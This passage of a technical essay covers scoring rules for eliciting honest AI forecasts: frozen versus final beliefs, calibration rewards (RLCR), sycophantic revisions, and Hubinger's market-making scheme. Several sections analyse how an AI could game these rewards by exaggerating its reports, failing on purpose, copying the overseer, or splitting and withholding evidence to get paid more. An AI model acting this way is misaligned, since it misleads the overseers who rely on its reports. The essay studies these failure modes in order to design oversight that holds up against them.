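Finally, a single forecast at a fixed time leaves less room for strategy. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which every signal equals the true value plus or minus the same unknown error, with equal probability. An expert receives one signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. Anyone who sees two different signals can average them to find the exact value. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public will work out the answer on Monday and leave the expert nothing to add. If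 the expert stays silent until Tuesday, it has a 75% chance of being able to announce the exact value then. Under a market scoring rule with a logarithmic score, staying silent gives the expert a higher expected score.

One of Ban's remedies is to reward each forecaster with only the lowest of its scores, so that a second prediction can never raise its reward. The forecaster then makes a single honest prediction, but the public doesn't hear what it learns later. Ban prefers to shrink the reward for later predictions, which leads forecasters to report promptly and honestly again in most of the paper's settings.

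### What immutable beliefs leave out

The assumption of immutable beliefs means that each forecaster treats the others' reports as fixed numbers that carry no information about the event. Witkowski and colleagues think this assumption suits wagering, where people bet because they have agreed to disagree, but is too limited for forecasting, where people usually expect others to know something they don't.

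An AI whose forecast is frozen can still expect reports it hasn't seen to be higher when the event is going to happen, so freezing the forecast does not make the assumption true. Some reward schemes let the AI gain more reward by acting on that expectation.

The simplest scheme of this kind multiplies one forecaster's score by another forecaster's report. This would be harmless if the second report were constant, because scaling a proper score leaves it proper. But suppose the second forecaster always knows the outcome, and reports 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The first forecaster then earns nothing unless the event happens, so it should report 100% whatever it believes.

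The earlier case of the expert and three novices (Witkowski and colleagues call them "rookies") is a milder version. The mechanism compares forecasters two at a time and multiplies their scores by a number that depends on the other two forecasters' reports. When it compares the expert with one novice, the other two novices report z and z′, and the multiplier is (z + z′ + 0.1)/2.1. Each novice reports either 0.7 or 0.3, so the multiplier is 0.71 if both report 0.7, 0.52 if they differ and 0.33 if both report 0.3. Novices are right 70% of the time. If the event is going to happen, these three cases have probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the average multiplier is 0.60. If it isn't, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.49, and the average is 0.45.

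A forecaster who believes p, and whose quadratic score has an average weight of w₁ when the event happens and w₀ when it doesn't, does best to report

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

With p = 0.8 and these weights, that is 0.843, the exaggerated report from the earlier example. Exaggerating raises the expert's chance of winning the prize by only about 0.03 percentage points, but the distortion grows as the other forecasters become better informed.

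An overseer could create this problem by accident if it gives more weight to questions on which its own estimate is high, perhaps because a high estimate means a dangerous software bug is likely. Suppose its estimate is always 0.7 or 0.3 and points to the right answer 70% of the time. An AI that believes the probability is 60% then does best to report about 67%, even if the overseer keeps its estimate secret.

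Witkowski and colleagues therefore require a stronger condition, robust incentive compatibility. A mechanism meets it if honesty is a forecaster's best policy however the other reports and the outcome might be related, as long as the outcome's probability matches the forecaster's belief. Immutable beliefs are the special case in which the other reports are constants, so a mechanism that meets the robust condition is also incentive compatible for immutable beliefs, but the reverse isn't true.

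A relative score passes the robust test, and their own mechanism uses one. It gives each of n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

and then holds a lottery. They prove that some randomness is unavoidable, since no deterministic contest for a single prize can make honesty strictly best.

Dividing scores instead of subtracting them can reward a forecaster for misreporting its belief. Suppose two forecasters share a prize in proportion to their quadratic scores. One always reports 100%, and the other believes the probability is 50%. The second can expect 71% of the prize if it reports 50% and 74% if it reports 80%. An overseer that compares an AI's frozen forecast with its own estimate should therefore subtract one score from the other and keep the stakes independent of both.

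### Writing claims down before a challenge

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, October 2026) directly tests the value of an early record when a user challenges an agent's work. Language models often give way to such challenges even when the work is correct, a form of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). In Bui's method, the agent writes a private list of its main claims before it reads the user's message, with the evidence for each and a probability that it is true.

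The agent then follows a rule based on the probability it gave the claim. If that probability was at least 50%, the agent responds to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking which case failed, and it checks a specific complaint. If the probability was less than 50%, the agent fixes the problem the user names, or asks what the user means if that isn't clear.

Bui tested five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon, on eight benchmarks covering coding, professional reports, exam questions and financial analysis. The two measures that matter most here are false reversals, in which mistaken criticism leads the agent to break or abandon correct work, and successful corrections, in which valid criticism leads it to fix a fault.

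In reviews of code patches, a complaint that named no failing case lowered the ordinary agents' confidence about as much whether the code was right or wrong. These agents reversed 744 of 6,074 correct judgements (12.2%), while agents that had recorded their claims first reversed 1 of 6,130.

A study of finished reports and calculations varied when the agent wrote the record. It pooled 100 trials across the five models.

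| What the agent did | Correct drafts it broke, of 75 | Flawed drafts it fixed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept no record | 41 | 24 |
| Wrote the record after reading the complaint | 34 | 24 |
| Wrote it before, without probabilities | 32 | 23 |
| Wrote it before, with probabilities | 9 | 23 |

Writing the same record after the complaint recovered little of the benefit, which is good evidence that timing matters. The last two rows are harder to compare, because removing the probabilities also meant changing the revision rule.

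The instruction to stand firm unless the user offers new evidence may explain more of the improvement than the record does. In a separate run on the same 20 scenarios, ordinary agents broke 35 of 75 correct drafts. Agents that Bui gave only this instruction broke 4, and agents with the full record broke none. On difficult exam questions where half the users' hints were valid, the record raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed) from 71.6% to 79.0%. The instruction alone raised it to 78.8%.

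The records also led models to reject some valid corrections. On SycEval, a benchmark of responses to pushback, false reversals fell for all five models, but balanced accuracy fell for four of them. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the published figures imply that successful corrections dropped from about 64% to 46%. In another test, agents submitted code, a reviewer challenged one requirement, and hidden tests determined whether the reviewer was right. Across four models, valid bug reports that led to no edit rose from 25 of 98 to 42 of 95. Three of the four models still finished with more working patches because they also did less damage to correct code.

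Early records did worst when the early work was poor. In a financial task, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation and kept it when the user offered a helpful hint. In coding sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, Bui also tried writing the record only when the agent was less than 90% confident. This raised successful corrections from 52% to 74% on Gemini 3.8 Flash but lowered them from 50% to zero on 3.6 Flash, and all four models completed fewer tasks.

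Bui changed the models' instructions but did not train the models or reward them for accurate records, so the results support recording a belief before feedback arrives more directly than they support scoring it.

### Why an early forecast can be hard to abandon

The main objection to freezing a forecast is that a forecaster who has committed to a number may be reluctant to revise it. The forecaster could have a good reason for this if other people judge its ability by how often it changes its mind.

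Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates their own information, but later they become too conservative and won't change their investments when new information arrives.

The same desire for a good reputation produces both mistakes. In an example that is not from the paper, two forecasters estimate a quantity whose prior variance is 1. The better forecaster's signals have an error variance of 0.25, and the worse one's have an error variance of 1. If both update correctly, the better forecaster's first revision has a standard deviation of 0.89, against 0.71 for the worse one, because it gives its more accurate signal more weight. By the second signal the better forecaster is already close to the truth, so the standard deviation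 of its revision is only 0.30, against 0.41 for the worse one. An observer who can't see the signals will therefore take a large first revision as a sign of skill and a large second revision as a sign that the first was wrong. A forecaster who cares about the observer's opinion will exaggerate the first revision and shrink the second.

However, changing one's mind doesn't always look bad. *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li 2007) models an agent who reports twice, with a better signal the second time. If able agents' signals improve faster than mediocre agents', an able agent trusts its new signal and switches, while a mediocre agent may stick to its first report, gambling that it will look right from the start. If the employer's future decisions also depend heavily on accuracy, an agent who switches is more likely to be able than one who doesn't. But if mediocre agents' signals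 improve faster, both types stick to their first reports so much that the second report becomes useless.

Li finds that a single final report works better when the employer only needs to know which outcome is more likely, and that an early report followed by a final one works better when the decision requires a very precise estimate. An overseer that wants the early forecast has to collect it early, because an agent asked for both reports at the end may give its final view twice to look consistent.

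An overseer with a scoring rule can reward accuracy directly, unlike the employer in Li's model, who can't write a contract that depends on the outcome. But the AI's reputation still matters if the overseer also uses the forecasts to decide which AI to deploy and treats revisions as a sign of weakness.

Rewarding people for accuracy doesn't remove this pressure. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) asked students to estimate the number of times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. Everyone knew the number was the same in both, and students were paid more for each estimate the closer it was to the true number. In one version, another participant then chose one of two estimators for a third, paid task, knowing only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters of these participants chose the more consistent estimator.

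Estimators who expected consistency to help them win a job gave two answers that differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a control group where nobody was selecting estimators. In the control group, people with smaller gaps were more accurate, so consistency was a useful sign of skill. That relationship disappeared in the group where consistency could win the job. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, likewise conclude that people act consistently because others value it. An overseer that selects AIs for stable forecasts risks getting forecasts that are stable but no longer informative.

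### Does separate scoring remove the cost?

A natural reply is that commitment does no harm if the overseer scores the early forecast by itself and attaches no penalty to later changes. The AI would receive

S(first forecast, outcome) + S(second forecast, outcome)

If each forecast is scored with a strictly proper rule and the first forecast affects nothing else, the AI does best to report its current belief each time. Its second score doesn't depend on how much its forecast has changed.

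A penalty for changing a forecast would give the AI a reason to misreport its updated belief. Suppose new evidence should take an AI from 0.60 to 7/9, as in the earlier example of combined signals, and the overseer adds half the squared change to the AI's Brier loss. The AI then minimizes its expected loss by reporting about 0.72. Its first forecast would still be honest, because a good reasoner doesn't expect its belief to rise or fall on average.

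If the second score is relative to a baseline, the overseer must also keep the first forecast from influencing that baseline. One way is to keep the first forecast sealed until the second is submitted.

So the reply works for an agent that cares only about its scores. People care about other things too, as another of Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 experiments shows. Participants estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. Twenty-eight wrote down a first estimate, which the experimenter recorded. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615, and that such averages are often close to the truth. Only the final estimate affected pay, so nobody lost money by revising.

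For 23 of the 28 people who had committed, the hint was at least as close to the truth as their first estimate. Yet their final estimates were on average 464 peas further from the hint than the other group's, and 512 further from the truth. About 28% of them ended within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of those who hadn't committed. The sample is small, and the difference in distance from the hint is only borderline significant on one of the two statistical tests. But Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, also find that writing down an initial estimate makes final beliefs substantially less accurate, and they attribute the effect to people's internal desire to be consistent. If that is right, an overseer can't remove the effect just by removing the penalty.

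Other evidence points the opposite way. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked people to predict how well they would do on a hard set of anagrams. Some reported their prediction before the task and others afterwards. Those who committed beforehand made predictions further from their actual results and changed their beliefs about their verbal ability more. In another study, people who committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before seeing the results no longer judged the evidence by whether it suited their existing beliefs.

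One possible explanation is that the participants committed to different kinds of things. The people guessing peas had committed to an answer, and then had to decide whether a hint was good enough to abandon it. Ebersole's participants had committed to a prediction that their own results could plainly contradict, or to a view of how good a piece of evidence was. This suggests asking an AI to record both its forecast and what evidence would change it.

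Neither set of experiments settles what a trained AI would do. Falk and Zimmermann's participants didn't know that a hint was coming and earned nothing for their first estimates, whereas an AI could know about both stages and receive a score for each. Bui's agents also had no penalty for revising, but they had a rule for when to keep their work, so either the rule or the record could have caused their missed corrections.

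An overseer can also run two copies of the same AI on the same question, which isn't possible with people. It can ask only one copy for an early forecast, then give both the same new evidence. If the copy that made no early forecast makes better final forecasts over many questions, the difference measures how much committing early hurts the final forecasts. The overseer can then take early forecasts from the copy that commits and final forecasts from the one that doesn't.

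## The case for scoring only the final belief

An overseer usually acts on the last probability it receives. If on Monday an AI gives a software patch a 60% chance of working, on Thursday it raises that to 90%, and on Friday the overseer decides whether to release the patch, Monday's figure no longer affects the decision. The overseer can therefore apply a proper scoring rule to the last report and ignore the earlier ones.

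Scoring only the final belief gives the AI a reason to use all the evidence it can find. Under the Brier score, an AI that honestly reports a probability p expects a loss of p(1 − p). Suppose it believes 60%, and a test result will move it to either 90% or 30% with equal probability. Without the result, it expects a loss of 0.24. With the result, it expects the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the general result that, if agents share a prior, the one with more information has the higher expected score under any strictly proper rule. An AI with a frozen forecast can't improve its expected score this way because it can't use evidence that arrives after the freeze.

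Scoring only the final belief also gives the AI no reason to defend an earlier forecast. If it once said 60% and now believes 7/9, as in the earlier example of combined signals, repeating 60% would raise its expected loss by about 0.03 with no offsetting reward. And if the AI never had to state an early forecast, it can't become attached to one.

### Rewarding answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), scores a final belief in this way. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Here the model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and only then states a confidence q. Apart from a reward for following this format, what it earns depends only on the answer and the confidence:

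reward if the answer is right: 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if the answer is wrong: −q²

Developers more often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance, and the AI's confidence doesn't affect its score.

Adding a Brier score might seem to create a new problem. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The reward for correctness prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best to state q = p, because q affects only the Brier term. Its expected reward is then

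p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberate error earns 0.

The logarithmic score lacks this property. Under it, the 60% answer would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence near zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the incentives for correctness and calibration are compatible under any bounded proper score, as long as the reward for a right answer is large enough.

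On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 62.1% correctly when trained with RLCR and 63.0% when trained on correctness alone. The RLCR model's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On mathematics problems, the two models were about equally accurate, and the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26.

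The results were weaker on six datasets that the models had not trained on. Training on correctness alone raised the average calibration error there from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. A model whose confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average is still a poor guide for an overseer. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence, so a model can report that a patient probably has tuberculosis but may have pneumonia.

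Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out exactly which rewards keep both incentives. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The conditions are equivalent to:

f′(c) = (1 − c)·w(c) and g′(c) = −c·w(c), for some w(c) that is never negative

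f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches zero

The first line means the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Raising c slightly raises the score if the answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong, and these effects balance on average exactly when c equals the true probability that the answer is right. Together with the first line, the second ensures that a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one given with the same confidence, so the model can't gain by failing on purpose.

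If the overseer multiplies the Brier term by k, then f starts at 1 − k and g starts at 0, so k must not exceed 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight allowed. Under the logarithmic score, f starts at minus infinity, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. The overseer can also use w to choose which errors to penalize most. For example, an overseer that releases patches only when confidence is above 95% could make w large around 0.95.

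Tan and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model with several of these rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs missing, its accuracy was as follows:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
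| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, a model gains by failing on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. This fits the pattern in the table, where accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the same reward did almost no damage on one of the mathematics datasets, so models don't always learn to fail on purpose during training.

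The loophole exists because the AI chooses the claim it assigns a probability to. When the overseer chooses the claim, such as "the shipment will arrive by Friday", the AI can't make the question easier by answering badly, so the Brier score works without a separate reward for correctness.

### First, last and average scores

Scoring the last report requires a deadline. Without one, an AI forecasting whether a delivery will arrive could wait until the van was outside and then report 99%. Schoenebeck and colleagues distinguish information that is useful only before a deadline from information that loses value as time passes. If an overseer will make one decision on a known date, they can score the last report before that date. If they may have to act on any day, they need good forecasts throughout and can average the scores of daily reports.

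Suppose a question stays open for ten days. The right belief is 0.5 until day six, when new evidence moves it to 0.9. The table shows the expected Brier loss of three AIs under each way of scoring.

| When the AI updates | First report | Last report | Average over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Day ten | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.234 |
| Day six | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

An overseer can't distinguish these AIs by their first reports, since they all knew the same things on day one. The last reports show which of them used the evidence but not how soon, so the overseer has to use the average to reward the AI that updated promptly.

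Averaging the scores doesn't punish an AI for changing its mind, even if a revision to 0.9 makes the earlier 0.5 look bad. As with scoring a first and a second forecast separately, each report affects only its own score, as long as it doesn't affect what the AI learns later or how the overseer scores its later reports. Each day the AI stays at 0.5 after the evidence arrives adds (0.9 − 0.5)²/10 = 0.016 to its expected loss.

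Averaging daily scores does give an AI a reason to misreport its belief when the number of days depends on the outcome. Suppose an AI thinks on day one that a shipment has a 50% chance of arriving on day two and will otherwise never arrive. The day-one score makes up half of the average if the shipment arrives, because the question closes after two reports, but only a tenth if it never arrives, because there are ten reports. The AI then gets its best expected score by reporting 83% on day one. The overseer can fix this by dividing the total score by ten in both cases.

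An average also counts losses from before the evidence existed. The first five days contribute 0.125 of the prompt AI's average loss of 0.17. An AI that started forecasting on day six would have an average loss of 0.09 without being any better, so the overseer should compare AIs only over the same days.

### Asking how much the AI expects to learn

Sometimes the overseer has to decide whether to wait. Suppose two AIs each give a patch a 50% chance of working, but one expects tonight's tests to show whether it works and the other expects them to reveal nothing. Whether to wait until tomorrow depends on which AI is right about the tests, but their stated probabilities don't show this disagreement. Chambers and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to "Dynamic Belief Elicitation"*, show that an agent's current probabilities for the outcome are enough for only a very narrow class of decisions that unfold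 over time.

Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, had already designed rewards that draw out the missing information. In their main example, a student about to take a pass-fail test has a prior probability p of passing, will have a posterior q after taking it, and later learns the result. Scoring p and q separately with the quadratic rule gives the student an incentive to report both honestly, but it doesn't reveal how much the student expected to learn from taking the test.

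A choice between two offers can show how much a student expects to learn about whether they passed a test. The first offer is $6 for certain. The second lets the student wait until after the test, then choose either a bet that pays $10 if they passed or one that pays $10 if they failed. A student who starts with a 50% belief that they will pass and expects to learn nothing more values the second offer at $5, so they take the $6. A student who expects to know the result values the second offer at $10, so they wait.

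Chambers and Lambert turn this into a scoring scheme, first for a student who will learn either everything or nothing. Before the test, the student reports p and the probability α of learning everything. These two numbers imply an expected score for the later report:

1 − (1 − α)·p·(1 − p)

After the student has reported q and the result is known, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is higher than the expected score, the student receives the number. Otherwise the student receives the actual score of q. The student receives the score of p either way. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the expected score is 0.9. A student who claimed α = 1 would turn down a payment of 0.95 for a score worth 0.9 on average, so exaggerating α lowers the expected payment. Understating α also lowers it, because the student could receive a number below 0.9 instead of the score.

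Chambers and Lambert show why an overseer can't simply ask the AI to predict its own later belief and reward it for being right. Slightly misstating the later belief barely raises the expected loss under the quadratic rule, but it can noticeably improve the prediction's score. Suppose an AI predicts that it will end up at 0.7, but its belief after seeing the evidence is 0.9. If the overseer gives equal weight to the squared error of the prediction and the Brier loss of the final report, the AI does best to report 0.8. Rewarding an AI for predicting how much it will change its mind may therefore lead it to change its mind by the predicted amount.

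The full method extends to any number of dates, and Chambers and Lambert prove that it makes honesty strictly optimal. But it is demanding, because the agent must state a probability for each belief it might later hold. The version with α may be enough for an overseer deciding whether to wait for one test.

### Paying for the search

An AI may fail to update because looking for evidence takes more effort than a better score is worth. The same can be true of reasoning. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip the analysis of its own uncertainty, it used 113 tokens (the units of text a model produces) per HotpotQA question instead of 249, and its Brier loss rose from 0.21 to 0.23. If the overseer penalized the model by more than about 0.02 for those 136 extra tokens, skipping the analysis would be the better choice.

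*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper scoring rules encourage an expert to report its belief accurately, but they don't all give it the same reason to gather information that takes effort to obtain. The simplest remedy is to scale up the score. If a search lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.01 but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.02, tripling the score makes the search worthwhile and keeps honest reporting optimal. In RLCR, the overseer would also have to triple the reward for correctness to keep k at 1.

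If the overseer can't raise the stakes, it can change the shape of the scoring rule. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that maximises how much seeing the evidence raises the AI's expected score. For a single event, the best rule is V-shaped, with the expected score lowest at the prior and rising in a straight line on either side.

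With a prior of 50%, the V-shaped rule gives a reward of 1 if the outcome falls on the side of 50% that the AI chose, and 0 otherwise. A signal that is right 60% of the time raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, while under the Brier score it raises it by only 0.01. For a signal that is right 90% of the time, the gains are 0.40 and 0.16. The V-shaped rule therefore helps proportionally more when the evidence is weak, which is when an AI has the least incentive to look.

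With a prior of 90%, the overseer has to give a smaller reward for correctly predicting the likely outcome, because an AI that could get 1 for doing so would have little reason to check the evidence. The rule could give 1 if the AI reports less than 90% and the event doesn't happen, and 1/9 if the AI reports 90% or more and the event happens. An AI that hasn't checked expects 0.1 from either report, and evidence in either direction would raise the expected reward of one of them.

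The drawback is that under a V-shaped rule, as under the zero–one loss, the overseer learns only which way the evidence pointed. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores a strict preference for honesty. A mixture of 90% V-shaped and 10% Brier would give a reward of 0.091 for the weak signal in the first example, but the penalty for misstating the exact probability would be only a tenth of the usual Brier penalty. A V-shaped rule also requires the overseer to know the AI's prior. The familiar rules look better when the overseer knows little about what the AI might find. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal in some such settings.

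These results assume that the agent cares only about its average reward. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is scored from 0 to 100 by a quadratic rule. An honest report scores 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, averaging 81.25, while reporting 50% scores 75 either way. A cautious enough analyst will report 50%. Liu and Saona derive rules that correct for this when the overseer knows how risk-averse the agent is. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the problem is probably more serious for human forecasters than for AIs trained this way.

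In many searches, the agent decides after each stage whether to continue. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, ask whether an overseer can get more effort by varying the reward over time than by scoring a single report at the end. In each period, their agent can exert effort for a chance of finding one important piece of evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. The overseer sees neither the effort nor the evidence.

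They prove that rewarding only the final report elicits as much effort as any other scheme in three cases: when finding nothing is uninformative, when any discovery settles the question, and when there is only one kind of discovery to make. The last case covers an AI that looks for a bug in a patch and grows more confident that there is none the longer it finds nothing. If the overseer cut the reward for saying "no bug" as that answer became more likely, in order to keep the AI looking, the AI would foresee the cut and the search would be worth less to it from the start.

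Rewards that vary over time can do better when the search is long and the AI may find inconclusive evidence for either answer. Even then, the overseer shouldn't raise the reward over time, because the AI could stop working and wait for the higher reward. This supports final scoring fairly strongly, since the overseer gives up nothing in several natural cases and doesn't have to monitor the search.

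An overseer who doesn't know how much reward makes searching worthwhile for the AI can try different rules and watch the results. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose total shortfall from the best rule grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds goes up eightfold. The algorithm requires the overseer to see how much effort the agent chose, which is realistic if the overseer logs an AI's searches. It also assumes that the agent considers only the current round, and an AI that anticipated later rounds might pretend to need more reward than it does.

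### When the final belief is a copy

The main objection to an absolute final score is that it also rewards copying, but subtracting the overseer's score does not weaken the incentive to copy. For example, GRPO, the training algorithm that Damani and colleagues use, samples a group of responses to each question (32 in their case) and compares each response's reward with the group's average. On a question about a fixed event, the overseer's score is the same for all 32 responses, so subtracting it leaves every comparison unchanged.

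A relative score helps an overseer choose between AIs, and it also helps when an AI chooses its own questions. Suppose the AI's absolute score is 1 minus the Brier loss. It expects to score 0.99 by copying an accurate overseer estimate of 99%, but only 0.79 by copying an accurate estimate of 70%, so it will look for questions whose answers the overseer already knows. With a relative score, it expects zero from copying either estimate and can expect to gain only on questions where it can improve on the overseer's estimate.

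To get an independent opinion, the overseer has to control what the AI sees, because neither score provides one. The overseer can let the AI search, run tests and revise until the deadline, and reveal its own estimate only after the AI's last report. That report will then lack the accuracy it would have gained from the overseer's evidence, but the overseer can combine the two estimates itself if it knows how much of the evidence behind them overlaps.

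## The case for paying an AI when it changes the overseer's mind

An overseer can score a frozen forecast or a final belief only if it later learns the answer, and it may never learn how a plan it rejected would have gone. Katja Grace's proposal in *how to buy a truth from a liar* avoids this problem because the buyer pays for changes in their own opinion and never has to compare that opinion with an outcome.

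Grace imagines a buyer with a yes-or-no question and an expert who has a lot of evidence. The buyer can check that any piece of evidence is real, but can't tell what the expert has left out, so the expert could probably make a case for either answer. Grace proposes paying the expert every time the buyer changes their mind within an agreed period.

Suppose the period is about to end and the buyer holds an opinion that the rest of the expert's evidence would overturn. The expert can earn one more payment by handing over that evidence. An expert who wants as much money as possible will therefore do so, and the buyer will end up with the conclusion that the evidence as a whole supports.

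For example, suppose an overseer will release a software patch only if it thinks the patch will probably work, and its initial estimate is 33%. An AI knows that the patch passed two tests, each of which multiplies the odds that it works by 4, and failed a third, which divides them by 16. When the AI shows one passed test, the overseer's estimate rises to 67%, and the AI earns a payment. If the AI stopped there, the overseer would release a patch that probably doesn't work. But the AI can earn a second payment by showing the failed test, which lowers the estimate to 11%. Showing the other passed test would only bring the estimate back to 33%, which wouldn't change the decision, so the AI has no reason to show it. The overseer makes the right decision, but its estimate is 11% when all the evidence together supports 33%. Grace acknowledges that the buyer may not see all of the evidence.

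The payments must be worth more to the AI than anything else it could gain. If the release of the patch were worth as much to the AI as three payments, it would stop after the first passed test. The expert also has to trust the buyer, who could be persuaded by the evidence and refuse to admit it. Grace proposes requiring the buyer to act on whatever official opinion they hold when the period ends. If no action depends on the question, the buyer can commit to a bet.

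Grace's scheme requires only one thing of the buyer's reasoning, which is some chance that seeing all the evidence would change their mind. It works even for questions about what someone ought to do, and the expert doesn't have to share or understand the buyer's values. However, the buyer must be able to check the evidence, or an AI could be paid for test results it invented.

### Splitting the evidence

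According to Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano concluded that Grace's proposal was untenable because a liar who plans ahead would split its information into arbitrarily small pieces to get the most money.

Suppose an AI has ten test results for a patch, six passes and four failures. Each pass doubles the odds that the patch works, and each failure halves them. The overseer starts at 50% and pays the AI for how far each disclosure moves the overseer's estimate, in either direction. If the AI shows all ten results together, the estimate goes from 50% to 80%, and the AI earns 0.30. If it shows them one at a time, alternating passes and failures for as long as it can, it earns 1.63. The overseer ends at 80% in both cases but pays more than five times as much in the second for the same evidence.

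An overseer who knew that the AI was choosing the order of evidence could allow for that choice when updating. But even a perfectly rational overseer gives a larger total reward, on average, when evidence is split up. Suppose an AI has run a quick test that is right 75% of the time and a full test that settles the question. If it reports only the full test, the overseer moves from 50% to 0% or 100%, and the AI earns 0.50. If it always reports the quick test first, the overseer moves by 0.25, then by another 0.25 if the quick test was right or 0.75 if it was wrong, so the AI earns 0.625 on average. With more suitable pieces of evidence, the expected total can grow without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of pieces.

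Paying for the square of each movement in the overseer's belief solves the problem if the overseer updates rationally. The AI in the last example would then earn 0.25 on average whether or not it reported the quick test, and splitting the evidence into more reports could not raise the expected total above 0.25. But an overseer who took the ten test results at face value would still pay about three times as much for the alternating sequence as for the single report.

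AI systems do respond to incentives of this kind, as the monitor paid per report in Chen, Peng and colleagues' simulated market did.

### A predictor and an adversary

Hubinger accepts that a far-sighted AI would split its evidence, and concludes that the AI must be myopic. An AI that cares only about the payment for its current message gains nothing by saving evidence for the next one. With the ten test results, it would show all six passes at once, raising the overseer's estimate to 98%. It would then show all four failures in its next message, lowering the estimate to 80%.

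Hubinger sees the need for myopia as an advantage. He argues that nearly every current approach to alignment needs some form of it, and that most need the AI to ignore everything beyond the current episode (one whole debate, for example). It is hard to check how far ahead a planning AI looks. But an AI that should care only about its current step shouldn't plan over several steps at all, so an inspector only has to detect whether it does. Hubinger suspects this is easier, though the post includes no test of it.

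The proposal trains two models, a predictor as the market maker and an adversary as the trader. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the person will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary, which can query the predictor, writes an argument meant to move the next prediction as far as possible from this one.
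3. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. The person reads the adversary's arguments and states a probability, h.

If pₜ is the prediction at step t, the two losses are:

predictor's loss: −h·log pₜ − (1 − h)·log(1 − pₜ)

adversary's loss: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is the logarithmic loss with the person's opinion, h, in place of an outcome, so it is lowest when pₜ equals h. The adversary does best by moving the prediction as far as it can in either direction.

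Hubinger derives the adversary's objective from a trader who can influence the outcome they bet on. Suppose "yes" shares cost p, and the trader can change the true probability to q. If q is higher than p, each dollar spent on "yes" shares earns an expected profit of (q − p)/p. If q is lower, each dollar spent on "no" shares earns an expected profit of (p − q)/(1 − p). At a price of 80 cents, raising the probability to 90% earns 12.5 cents per dollar, and lowering it to 70% earns 50 cents. In both directions, the trader earns more by moving the probability further. If the price is stable even though such a trader could act, it should already reflect everything the trader could do.

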